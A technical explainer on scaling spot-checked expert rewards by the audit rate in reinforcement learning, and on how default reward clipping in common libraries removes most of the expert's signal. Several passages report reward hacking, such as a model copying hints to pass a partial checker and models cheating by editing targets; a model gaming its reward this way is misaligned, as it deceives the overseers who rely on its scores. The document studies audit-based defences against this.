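# Reward clipping and value-target clipping when expert rewards are spot-checked and scaled up

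## Why a spot-checked reward is divided by the audit rate

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and reward. The system produces an output, a judge gives it a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers have used the method on games and robots for decades, and it is now a standard stage in training language models.

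Sometimes only a human expert can be trusted to judge a model's outputs, but no expert can read every output of a large training run. The developer can instead have the expert check, or audit, a small random share of them. The audit rate p is the probability that a given output is audited, and the expert reward r is the reward the expert assigns. If the training code divides each audited output's reward by p, the training signal is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the signal from auditing every output. However, dividing by a small p makes the few audited rewards very large.

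### Policies, rewards and critics

The system being trained is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. For a language model, the policy π(y|x) is the probability of writing response y to prompt x, and it depends on the model's parameters θ. Training adjusts θ to maximize J, the average reward over prompts and the policy's own responses.

Policy gradient methods compute the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest. Changing θ affects J only through the probabilities, so the gradient of J is the sum, over all responses, of the reward times the gradient of π(y|x). The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs:

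∇J = E[r · s], where s = ∇ log π(y|x).

The score vector s (the name is unrelated to grading) points in the direction that makes response y more likely. The algorithm draws a batch of N outputs, multiplies each output's score vector by its reward, and averages the results. A reward of +1 moves the parameters toward repeating the output, −1 moves them away from it, and +100 moves them a hundred times as far as +1. The argument for dividing by p depends entirely on the reward entering only as a multiplier.

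Many algorithms add a critic, a second learned function that predicts future reward from a prompt or, in tasks with several steps, from the current state. The critic's training target is called the value target. The algorithm subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward and multiplies the score vector by this difference, called the advantage, so an output counts as good only when its reward exceeds the prediction. Because score vectors average to zero over the policy's own outputs, subtracting a prediction that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average gradient, and it usually reduces the gradient's noise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for language models, has no critic and compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt.

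### The scaled reward

Automatic judges cost little, but a policy can learn to satisfy them without doing the task. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, with an automatic checker that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that began wrongly but ended with the right two digits, so copying the hint passed the check. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor using only the training record can detect the problem, because the record looks the same whether or not the accepted answers are right, so information about correctness has to come from outside it. When they audited every accepted response and used the audits to correct the gradient,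 correctness reached 97.2%. When they audited one accepted response in four, it reached 95.2%.

Suppose, then, that a random draw decides for each output whether the expert audits it. Let M be 1 if the audit happens, which has probability p, and 0 if it does not. The scaled reward is

Z = M r / p.

An audited output gets r/p and every other output gets zero. For a given output, the mean of Z is

E[Z] = p · (r/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = r.

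The mean of Z² is p · r²/p² = r²/p, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

Var(Z) = r²/p − r² = r²(1 − p)/p.

Suppose an expert gives +1 to a good output and −1 to a bad one, and audits a batch of 1,000 outputs at a rate of p = 0.01. The expert sees about ten outputs, rarely fewer than four or more than sixteen. Dividing by p scales their rewards to +100 or −100, while the remaining outputs, about 990, get zero. If 600 of the outputs are good and 400 are bad, full auditing would give a total reward of 600 − 400 = +200. Spot-checking finds six good outputs and four bad ones on average, so the expected total is also +200. But each output's scaled reward has a variance of about 99, and the batch total has a standard deviation of about 315, so a single batch's total can easily have the wrong sign. The large rewards make training noisier, and the method relies on many batches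 to average out the noise.

The same cancellation carries over to the gradient. Hold the batch of outputs fixed, so that the score vectors are fixed too, and average over the audit draw alone:

E[(1/N) Σ Zᵢ sᵢ] = (1/N) Σ E[Zᵢ] sᵢ = (1/N) Σ rᵢ sᵢ.

The right-hand side is the gradient estimate from a fully audited batch. Averaging it over the outputs the policy might have produced gives ∇J. This holds however good the policy is, however long the responses are and however rare good outputs are, because the gradient is linear in the reward, so replacing the reward with its average gives the average gradient.

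Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for GRPO in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. Their advantages are rewards minus the group's mean reward, which is again linear, so scaled audits give the same expected gradient as auditing every response that passed the cheap check. Their proof does not require the audit draws to be independent. Auditing whole groups of responses gives the same expected gradient as auditing responses picked singly, as long as each response's probability of being audited is the same under both methods.

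The result holds only if the designer knows p and p is above zero for every output whose reward matters, since no weight can make up for outputs that the expert can never see. The draw must not depend on what the expert would find, but it may depend on visible features of the output, in which case the code divides by the rate that applied to that output. Dividing by the rate does not reduce errors in the expert's judgment. The equality applies to the gradient before the training code does anything nonlinear to it. As Li and colleagues point out, the common practice of dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation breaks the equality, and adaptive optimizers and gradient clipping make the final parameter step nonlinear even when the gradient is right. Clipping the reward also breaks the equality.

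### From household surveys to model audits

Weighting by the inverse of a sampling probability comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) introduced the estimator now named after them in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Suppose a statistics office visits one urban household in ten and one rural household in a hundred. A plain average over the visited households would overrepresent urban ones. Counting each urban household ten times and each rural one a hundred times makes the estimated total right on average. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) write in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that the historically important step was proving that estimates can be unbiased even when units have different chances of selection. The proof requires those chances to be known and not zero, as p must be above. *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with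 Model-Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses the estimator, with the same 0-or-1 indicator, in gradient-based training.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed the problem of rare and expensive labels in blog posts in 2016. He considered a question-answering system that learns from human ratings of its answers. The system's answers change as it learns, so old ratings go stale and people have to keep supplying new ones throughout training. He thought the expense could be a lasting obstacle to methods of controlling AI that depend on human feedback. One remedy he discussed was to train an evaluator that predicts the ratings. Christiano and colleagues took this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and used the feedback to fit a reward function that scored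 the rest.

A fitted reward function can score every output, but like other inexpensive judges, it can overrate them. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against learned reward models and used two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. By the end of training, the larger models' scores did not support between 41% and 66% of the reward the policies had gained. The researchers then tested random audits during training. An audited response receives the trusted reward instead of the learned one, minus a fine if the learned reward had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They kept the product of the audit probability p and the fine constant, so the fine at a 2% audit rate was ten times the fine at 20%. This divides the fine by p but leaves the trusted reward unscaled, so the trusted-reward part of their scheme does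 not match full auditing on average.

Other recent work uses the full weighting. Moya and colleagues divide the score vector of each audited wrong answer by its audit probability, and they show that this gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient they need. *PAIR* (2026) applies Horvitz–Thompson weights at an earlier stage, in a setting where generating a response takes more resources than checking it.

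### Adding a cheap reward without adding bias

The scaled reward ignores everything the developer knows about the unaudited outputs. Usually there is something to go on, such as a test suite or a learned reward model. Write a for this cheap reward, which every output receives whether or not the expert audits it. The correction form is

a + M(r − a)/p.

An unaudited output keeps its proxy reward, a. An audited output gets a plus the expert's correction, r − a, divided by the audit rate, p. Since M/p has mean 1, the expected reward is a + (r − a) = r, so the proxy reward cancels even if it is badly wrong. By the linearity argument, the expected policy gradient again equals that of full auditing.

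Li and colleagues used this form in Countdown-Code, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. An answer that passed the basic test received a reward of 1.2. They wanted a full audit to give a cheating answer −0.8, and they audited 28% of the passing answers. A cheating answer that was caught therefore received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.94. Uncaught cheating answers kept their 1.2, so the average over all cheating answers that passed the test comes to −0.8.

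This form also has a precedent in surveys, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. The widely used generalized regression estimator is related to it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) uses the difference estimator to measure how often AI agents succeed at tasks when a second language model does most of the judging and humans audit a random sample. The estimate stays exactly unbiased even when the prediction used as a is wrong. In a simulated comparison of four agents, correcting the automatic judge with a single pair of error rates for all agents left a bias of up to 0.245 in an agent's estimated success rate, while random audits kept the bias below 0.003.

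A designer can also give the cheap reward, a, only part of its weight by using Mr/p − b(M/p − 1)a. Setting b = 0 gives the scaled reward, and b = 1 gives the correction form. The mean is r for any fixed b because M/p − 1 averages to zero, but the choice of b affects the variance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) relies on the same freedom when it combines human audits with a language model's annotations.

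The variance of the correction form is (r − a)²(1 − p)/p, which is small when the two judges' rewards are close. Suppose the cheap judge's reward in the batch of 1,000 is also +1 or −1. If the expert confirms a +1 from the cheap judge, the audited output gets +1, as it would have without the audit. If the expert gives −1 instead, the output gets 1 + (−2)/0.01 = −199. The variance is zero for outputs on which the judges agree and 396 for those on which they disagree, compared with 99 for every output under the scaled reward. The correction form has lower average variance as long as the judges disagree on fewer than a quarter of the outputs. It still produces large rewards, but only for audited outputs that the cheap judge got wrong, and these are about twice as large as under the scaled reward.

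### The reward clip

Both forms depend on rare, large rewards reaching the gradient at full size. A reward clip with bound c replaces any reward above c by c and any reward below −c by −c, and leaves everything in between as it was:

clip(Z) = min(max(Z, −c), c).

With c = 1, clipping leaves an ordinary expert reward of +1 or −1 unchanged. In the batch of 1,000, it changes each scaled reward of +100 to +1 and each −100 to −1, while the 990 or so zeros stay at zero.

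## Where training code clips rewards, and the reasons for it

Reward clipping spread through reinforcement learning with DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) wanted the same network design and settings to work for seven games. The reward at each step was the change in the game's score, and the games award points on very different scales.

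DQN's network is a critic that predicts the future reward of every available action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and a target, which is the reward just received plus the predicted reward from the next step onward. The gradient of a squared difference is proportional to the difference. If one game gives 1 point for a success and another gives 1,000, the errors and parameter steps in the second game can be a thousand times as large. A learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of each step) that suits the first game would be too high to train on the second.

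Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to +1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. They did this to limit the size of the error gradients and make it easier to use one learning rate for several games. They still evaluated DQN on the real scores. They warned that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones, which might hurt its play. DQN nonetheless beat earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

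This operation takes the sign of the reward, while a reward clip with bound 1 leaves rewards between −1 and 1 unchanged. Atari scores are whole numbers, so the two operations give the same result there. But an expert reward of 0.2 stays at 0.2 under the clip and becomes 1 under the sign operation. Software libraries use the word "clip" for both.

Mnih and colleagues kept reward clipping in the better-known version of DQN that *Nature* published in 2015, and it became part of the standard Atari setup. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes its side effect as aliasing, meaning that rewards of 1 and 1,000 look the same to the agent even when they come from very different game states. Researchers still clip rewards; for example, the Atari experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) train the policy and the critic on rewards of −1, 0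 and +1 but report the raw game scores.

### Ghosts and pellets

In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns up to 1,600. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) pointed out that DQN's clipping counts each of them as 1. An agent trained this way maximizes how often it receives a reward, regardless of the reward's size. Van Hasselt and colleagues accepted that the number of rewards is a good stand-in for the score in most Atari games, but didn't think designers could rely on this elsewhere. Clipping does nothing in Pong, where every reward is already −1, 0 or +1.

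Their alternative, Pop-Art, controls the scale without making unequal rewards equal, so a ghost still counts for up to 64 times as much as a pellet. The program keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the value targets and trains the network on standardized targets. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, converted back into points, stay the same.

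The researchers tested this on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, a refinement of DQN. One version clipped rewards and prediction errors, as DQN had, one used Pop-Art instead, and one used neither. Across 95% of the games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude with neither method, by almost four with clipping and by less than two with Pop-Art. This supports the original argument for clipping, because with neither method any single learning rate would be far too large for some games or far too small for others.

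Pop-Art and clipping had close overall scores. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34%. Results for individual games varied much more. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent, which received the same reward for a ghost as for a pellet. With Pop-Art, scores rose sharply in Centipede and Gopher and fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

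Clipping led to better play in Time Pilot. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer style earned more points in the long run. Both agents discounted future rewards so heavily that only about the next dozen seconds mattered. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave this short horizon as one reason the true rewards led to a lower score. If so, clipping helped by partly making up for a different weakness in the agent.

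### Evidence that clipping helps ordinary training

A later comparison is more favorable to clipping. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added techniques from DreamerV3 to proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a widely used algorithm that trains a policy alongside a critic and limits how far one update can change the policy. DreamerV3 is a system that learns many kinds of task with the same settings. The most important technique, symlog, compresses the critic's targets by replacing x with sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), so a target of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a target of 1,000 becomes about 6.9. The code reverses the transformation when it reads the critic's predictions.

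Sullivan and colleagues ran PPO on 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping and with and without the new techniques, using three random seeds for each ablation. The games are a hard test of scale because their highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. The techniques made little difference when rewards were clipped. Without clipping, plain PPO did far worse. Adding the full set of techniques recovered most of the drop in performance, with symlog alone accounting for much of the recovery, but the result was still slightly worse than plain PPO with clipping. They concluded that reward clipping is a simple baseline that is hard to beat.

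They also tried the techniques on 35 simulated physics tasks whose total rewards always lie between 0 and 1,000. Each technique on its own did about as well as plain PPO or slightly worse. The techniques therefore seem to help mainly when the scale of the rewards is uncontrolled, and clipping already controls it. However, the main Atari measure was a median over games, which can hide a large loss on a game such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the size of a reward matters.

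### Capping a reward model's scores

Developers of language models have another reason to limit rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a policy can keep raising its scores from the learned reward model while its responses get worse, which is called reward hacking.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO and a learned reward model. They measured quality separately by how often a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's responses to those from before reinforcement learning. Without a limit on rewards, the reward model's scores climbed while this win rate fell. Capping the scores, for example by replacing every score above 5 with 5, reduced this reward hacking, and so did a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

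The kind of bound mattered. Fu and colleagues also tried a clip that kept each score within one standard deviation of the running mean. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, corrected for response length, the model trained this way had a win rate of 0% against its own starting point, and its responses were more than three times as long. Training with no limit gave a win rate of 0.1%. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1, based on the lowest and highest seen so far, gave 67%. Their own method gave 71%. It subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 0 and 1.

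The moving clip probably failed because its bounds rose along with the scores. As the policy produced more overrated responses, the mean score rose, and so did the highest reward the policy could earn. With a fixed ceiling, the policy gains nothing by pushing scores above it.

Fu and colleagues give two reasons why bounded rewards help. The first is that very high scores no longer reflect quality. The second is that large rewards make the critic harder to train, because the totals it must predict vary more. Their method helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and they take this as support for the second reason. Some of the apparent protection against reward hacking may therefore come from controlling the scale of rewards, which was Mnih and colleagues' aim.

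### Which reasons apply to expert rewards

Scaled rewards need scale control because they are mostly zeros with a few very large values, and neural networks have trouble learning from rare large numbers. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this by training a small network to convert binary numbers into integers between 0 and 1,023, except that every thousandth example had the answer 65,535. Plain gradient descent did best with a learning rate ten times smaller than Pop-Art's best rate, because the rare example would otherwise cause harmful jumps. At that smaller rate, the network hardly improved on the ordinary examples.

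Someone who sets the audit rate p and tells the expert what range of rewards to use knows the largest possible scaled reward before training starts, because it is the largest expert reward divided by p. The designers of DQN didn't have this advantage. They had to choose settings for games whose scoring they didn't want to build in, and a game's rewards could grow as the agent improved. A designer of spot-checked training can choose the learning rate and any clip bound to suit the largest scaled reward, and doesn't need to reuse the bound of 1 that suited Atari.

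Distrust of extreme scores is a weaker reason to clip scaled expert rewards than to clip reward model scores. When a reward model gives a response an unusually high score, the policy may have found one of the model's mistakes, and more training makes this more likely. A scaled reward of +100 is an expert's ordinary +1 divided by an audit probability of 0.01, so its size reflects how rarely the expert checks, not whether the expert was right. Experts do make mistakes, and a policy may learn to mislead them, but clipping the scaled reward treats a mistaken +1 and a correct +1 alike because both become +100. A designer who distrusts unusually large expert rewards can cap the reward r before dividing by the audit probability p. On average, training then matches auditing every output and capping each expert reward.

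In the correction form, the usual reason for clipping, distrust of the reward, applies to the cheap reward if it comes from a learned model. Capping the cheap reward doesn't change the average, provided the code uses the capped value both as the base reward and in the correction, because the cheap reward then cancels on average. The cap can also make the corrections smaller. Suppose the reward model gives 20 to a response that the expert scores at −1. At a 1% audit rate, the correction is (−1 − 20)/0.01 = −2,100. With the cheap reward capped at 5, it is −600. The code has to apply the cap before computing the correction, because capping the finished sum would remove most of the expert's contribution.

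The argument that clipping is acceptable because an agent can do well by counting rewards, whatever their size, fits Atari better than it fits audits. Under the correction form, the cheap rewards are like the pellets in Pac-Man, small and frequent, and the expert's corrections are like the ghosts, large and rare. An agent trained on the signs of its rewards gives both the same weight, so it will pursue the cheap rewards.

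### Clips in current libraries

Designers usually divide by p in the reward function, which passes its result to a training library. Any clipping in the library therefore applies to the scaled reward. Some libraries clip rewards by default.

OpenRLHF, a library for training language models, limits raw rewards to the range from −10 to 10 by default before it computes advantages, according to its *RL Training Guide* for version 0.10.2. If expert rewards are +1 and −1 before scaling, this limit clips the reward of every audited output once the audit rate is below 10%. Normalization by a running mean and standard deviation is a separate option, and a user who turns it on would need to check in the code whether it comes before or after the clip.

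The guide's main example also turns on a filter that drops samples with scores outside the range 0 to 1. In OpenRLHF, a reward function returns this score separately from the reward, but the guide's sample function sets the two equal. If a designer copied that function and returned +100 for both, the filter could drop the audited output, so the score should stay unscaled.

DeepSpeed-Chat, another language model trainer, builds the clip into its reward calculation. *Compute_rewards in PPO*, a GitHub issue by CZH-THU, quotes the function. It limits the reward model's score to a symmetric range set by a configuration value, then adds the result to the last token's penalty for moving away from the starting model, so only the score is clipped. The quoted function has no option to skip the clipping.

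Stable-Baselines3, a general reinforcement learning library, has two optional wrappers that clip rewards. A wrapper is code that a user places around the task. *Atari Wrappers* describes one that reduces each reward to its sign by default. The other, VecNormalize, divides each reward by the running standard deviation of the discounted reward totals, without subtracting a mean, and then clips the result to ±10 (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*).

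VecNormalize divides rewards before clipping them, so its bound of 10 is looser than OpenRLHF's. In a task where each episode is a single output and expert rewards are +1 or −1, the scaled reward has a standard deviation of about 1/√p, so the division reduces a reward of 1/p to about 1/√p. At an audit rate of p = 0.01, the result is 10, which equals the bound. At p = 0.04, it is 5, which is below the bound, while OpenRLHF's default would cut the same scaled reward from 25 to 10. In tasks with many steps, the running standard deviation also depends on the other rewards in the episode.

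Tianshou, also a general library, had a similar bound that was harder to notice. Tianshou's *Extend and fix reward/return normalizations* (August 2023) reported that the library's policy gradient code created a normalizer with a built-in clip value of 10. It added that most users were probably unaware of this value, which they could change only by altering the library's code while it ran.

The name of the `clip_rewards` setting in RLlib, Ray's reinforcement learning library, can mislead. According to Ray's *Algorithm Configuration API*, the default replaces rewards with their signs in Atari games and does nothing elsewhere. A number sets a symmetric bound, and a pair of numbers sets separate lower and upper bounds. Setting it to `True` replaces rewards with their signs in any task. In *PPO.train incorrect result*, a thread on Ray's forum, a user had set it to `True`, and the reply explained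 that this reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1. A designer who expects an ordinary clip at 1 would find small non-expert rewards enlarged to 1 and large expert corrections cut to the same size.

Other libraries don't clip rewards by default. PyTorch's *RewardClipping* is an optional step in the TorchRL library and has no preset bounds. In Hugging Face's TRL library for training language models, the RLOO algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. According to Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, reward clipping and division by the standard deviation are both off by default. The trainer still limits the size of the gradient to 1.0 by default, and a batch with a large audited reward can easily reach that limit. The configuration in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* has no setting for reward clipping.

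PPO implementations often have another clip, which restricts how the critic learns from its value targets. Its default is 0.5 in OpenRLHF and 0.2 in Hugging Face's PPO trainer. According to Ray's documentation, Ray's version is sensitive to reward scale, and users should raise it when they expect large values. Someone who removes the reward clip to keep scaled rewards at full size may therefore have to change the critic's clip too.

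| Setting | Default | When it applies | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clip in OpenRLHF | −10 to 10 | Unless the user changes it | On raw rewards, before advantages |
| Reward clip in DeepSpeed-Chat, as quoted by CZH-THU | Symmetric range from the configuration | Always, in the quoted function | Before adding the score to the penalty for leaving the starting model |
| VecNormalize in Stable-Baselines3 | −10 to 10 | When the user adds the wrapper | After division by a running standard deviation |
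| Atari wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 | Sign of the reward | When the user adds the wrapper | On the game's rewards |
| Normalizer in Tianshou, August 2023 | Clip value of 10 | Built in | As part of return normalization |
| `clip_rewards` in Ray's RLlib | Sign of the reward | Atari only | While processing collected data |
| Reward clip in TorchRL, from PyTorch | No bounds | When the user adds it | Where the user places it |
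| Reward clip for RLOO in Hugging Face's TRL | None | When the user sets a range | On rewards |
| Critic's value clip in OpenRLHF | 0.5 | With a critic | In the critic's training |
| Critic's value clip for PPO in Hugging Face's TRL | 0.2 | With PPO | In the critic's training |

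## Calculating how much expert reward a clip removes

At an audit rate of 1%, an expert's +1 is scaled up to 100, and OpenRLHF's default bound of 10 then cuts it to 10. Training averages over audited and unaudited outputs, so the loss from clipping is the amount by which it shrinks that average. A designer can calculate this before training from the size of the expert reward, the audit rate and the bound.

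### The effective cap

Suppose the expert would give a certain output the positive reward r. An audit happens with probability p and produces the scaled reward r/p, which the clip reduces to c if it is larger than c. Without an audit the scaled reward is zero, and the clip leaves it at zero. The mean of the clipped reward is

E[clip(Z)] = p · min(r/p, c) + (1 − p) · 0 = min(r, pc).

The last step multiplies both numbers inside the minimum by p. For a negative expert reward the same steps give −min(|r|, pc), so for either sign

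E[clip(Z)] = sign(r) · min(|r|, pc).

The right-hand side is the expert reward clipped at pc. So, on average, clipping scaled rewards at c has the same effect as auditing every output and clipping the expert's unscaled rewards at pc. The effective cap is pc, the largest expert reward that clipping leaves unchanged on average.

With c = 10 and p = 0.01, the effective cap pc is 0.1. An expert reward of 0.05 counts in full, while rewards of 1 and 5 both count as 0.1. The same cap applies in the policy gradient because an output's score vector s doesn't depend on whether the output is audited. The expected gradient becomes E[sign(r) · min(|r|, pc) · s] instead of E[r · s].

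This average depends on p and c only through their product. A bound of 10 with 1% audits and a bound of 1 with 10% audits both give a cap of 0.1 and the same expected gradient, although the run with more audits is less noisy. Similarly, in the GRPO proof by Li and colleagues, an audit scheme affects the expected gradient only through the product of each response's audit probability and the change in reward an audit would make.

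*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) derives the same kind of identity for a different weight, used when training one policy on text that another policy wrote. The weight is the trained policy's probability for a token divided by the writing policy's probability, and the code clips this ratio. Multiplying the clipped ratio by the writing policy's probability gives the trained policy's probability, clipped at bounds proportional to the writing policy's probability. A token that the writing policy rarely produces therefore has tight bounds, just as an output that the expert rarely audits has a low cap.

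The share of outputs a clip changes is a poor measure of how much expert reward it removes. In the batch of 1,000 outputs with a 1% audit rate, a clip at 1 changes about ten rewards but removes 99% of the expert's average contribution. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that a clip can shift an average only through rewards beyond the bound, and by no more than their average excess. The paper studies bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with random rewards, and its bound is high enough to make the shift negligible. With audits, the excess over the bound is |r|/p − c and occurs with probability p, so its average is |r| − pc. A lower audit rate makes the excess rarer but also larger, so the average doesn't shrink.

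Some of the library settings described earlier need a different formula. If the code keeps only each reward's sign, the mean is p · sign(r). For single-output episodes with expert rewards of ±1, VecNormalize's bound of 10 acts like a clip at 10/√p, so the effective cap on the mean is 10√p, which is 1 at an audit rate of 1% and about 0.32 at 0.1%.

### The surviving fraction

Dividing the clipped mean by the expert reward gives the surviving fraction, the share of the reward's average contribution that remains:

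surviving fraction = min(1, pc/|r|).

For expert rewards of +1 or −1, the fractions are:

| Audit rate | Clip at 1 | Clip at 5 | Clip at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For expert rewards of ±2, every entry halves. For ±0.5, every entry doubles, up to a maximum of 100%.

Wang and colleagues tested audit rates of 2% to 20%. At those rates, if an expert reward of ±1 were scaled up and then clipped at 1, 2% to 20% of its scaled value would remain. Clipping at 10 would leave 20% of the scaled value at an audit rate of 2%, and all of it at rates of 10% or higher.

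The same fraction appears in research on using a recommender system's old logs to estimate how well a new system would do. The standard method multiplies each logged reward by a weight w, the new system's probability of making the recommendation divided by the old system's. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) show in *Double Clipping* that capping the weights at U leaves a share U/w of each weighted reward whose weight exceeds U. An audit's weight is 1/p, so capping it at c leaves a share pc, as in the table.

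They also show that if rewards are never negative, this clipping can only make the estimate too low. Experts also give penalties, and for those the estimate is too high, so clipping makes good outputs look less good and bad outputs less bad. In *CAB*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe the missing share as an implicit guess of zero. At a surviving fraction of 1%, training averages the expert's verdict with zero, giving zero 99% of the weight.

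### When the loss only changes the step size

Losing 99% of every expert reward can be harmless. Suppose that every nonzero expert reward has the same size R, that every output has the same audit rate, and that training uses no other reward. A scaled reward can then only be R/p, −R/p or zero. Let k be the surviving fraction, min(1, pc/R). The clip turns R/p into kR/p and −R/p into −kR/p, and it leaves zero alone, so

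clip(Z) = kZ

for every output, whether or not the expert audits it. The gradient estimate from a batch of N outputs becomes

(1/N) Σ clip(Zᵢ) sᵢ = k · (1/N) Σ Zᵢ sᵢ.

The clipped gradient estimate has mean k∇J, which points in the same direction as ∇J. Under plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by k restores the original step. With p = 0.01, c = 1 and R = 1, k is 0.01, so the clipped run needs a learning rate 100 times as high. Given the same random draws, it passes through the same parameters as the unclipped run.

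The noise shrinks by the same factor as the signal. For an output with expert reward R, the clipped reward has mean kR and standard deviation kR√((1 − p)/p). The signal-to-noise ratio is the mean divided by the standard deviation:

kR / (kR√((1 − p)/p)) = √(p/(1 − p)).

The factor k cancels out of the ratio and the bound c doesn't appear in it, so the ratio is about 0.33 at an audit rate of 10% and 0.10 at an audit rate of 1%, with or without the clip. In the batch with 600 good and 400 bad outputs, a clip at 1 reduces the expected total from +200 to +2 and its standard deviation from about 315 to 3.15, so the total has the wrong sign as often as it did without the clip.

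This result seems to conflict with the usual argument for clipping in statistics, that it reduces variance but adds some bias. Cha and Cha (2025) make that argument for health trials in which a phone app repeatedly decides at random whether to prompt a participant. When the probability of a prompt is as extreme as 0.1 or 0.9, a few observations get very large weights, and clipping those weights can reduce the average squared error in small samples.

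Mean squared error is a misleading measure here, as a single audit draw shows. If the expert reward is 1 and the audit rate is 1%, the scaled reward is right on average and has a mean squared error of 99. Clipping at 1 reduces the error a hundredfold, to 0.99, but only by shrinking the estimate nearly to zero. Guessing zero every time, without employing an expert, would give an error of 1. Such shrinkage can be worth the bias to a statistician who needs an estimate of the right size, but policy training needs the right direction, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

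Many training runs don't need a new learning rate. The optimizer Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. *Adam* (2014) shows that multiplying every gradient by k multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by k, so the step stays the same. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator makes this cancellation approximate. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, cancels k in the same way.

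A limit on gradient size can make the otherwise equivalent clipped and unclipped runs differ, because the unclipped batch's gradient can exceed the limit while the clipped batch's gradient stays below it.

The equivalence also fails when training uses another reward, because the clip shrinks the expert reward relative to the other one. For example, DeepSpeed-Chat clips the score before adding the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If k is the fraction of the expert reward that survives the clip, the policy maximizes k times the expert reward minus β times the penalty. Dividing by k gives an equivalent goal, the full expert reward minus β/k times the penalty. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main runs. If 1% of the expert reward survived, that weight would act like 0.5, ten times the strongest penalty they tested.

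Clipping unequal expert rewards can change the goal even when there is no other reward. Training on average reward ranks policies as lotteries, by the probabilities they give to different outcomes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function preserve all such rankings. The rankings stay the same if a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, adds the same constant to the total reward of every possible course of events, or changes rewards for events that can't happen. A clip that reduces large rewards and leaves small ones unchanged does none of these.

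### Graded rewards

With OpenRLHF's bound of 10 and an audit rate of 5%, the effective cap is 0.5. Suppose a model can answer a research question in two ways. A cautious summary always earns 0.5 from the expert. An original analysis earns 3 if it works, which happens 30% of the time, and 0 otherwise.

Under full auditing, the summary is worth 0.5 and the analysis is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so training favors the analysis. The clip leaves the summary's scaled reward of 0.5/0.05 = 10 unchanged, so the summary is still worth 0.5. But it cuts the scaled reward for a successful analysis from 60 to 10, so a success counts as 0.5 instead of 3. The analysis is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and training favors the summary. The analysis would be the better choice at any success rate above one in six without the clip, but the clip prevents it from overtaking the summary at any success rate.

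*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the Atari game Bowling. If clipping makes one pin count as much as ten, every policy that always knocks down at least one pin is optimal in a single-throw game.

The problem is worse when an expert rates outputs from 1 to 10, because an effective cap of 0.5 makes every rating count as 0.5 on average. Score vectors average to zero, so a constant reward gives an expected gradient of zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from the ratings, but the audits still add noise to each step. Subtracting 5.5 from each rating before scaling would restore the difference between low and high ratings, but a 6 would still count as much as a 10.

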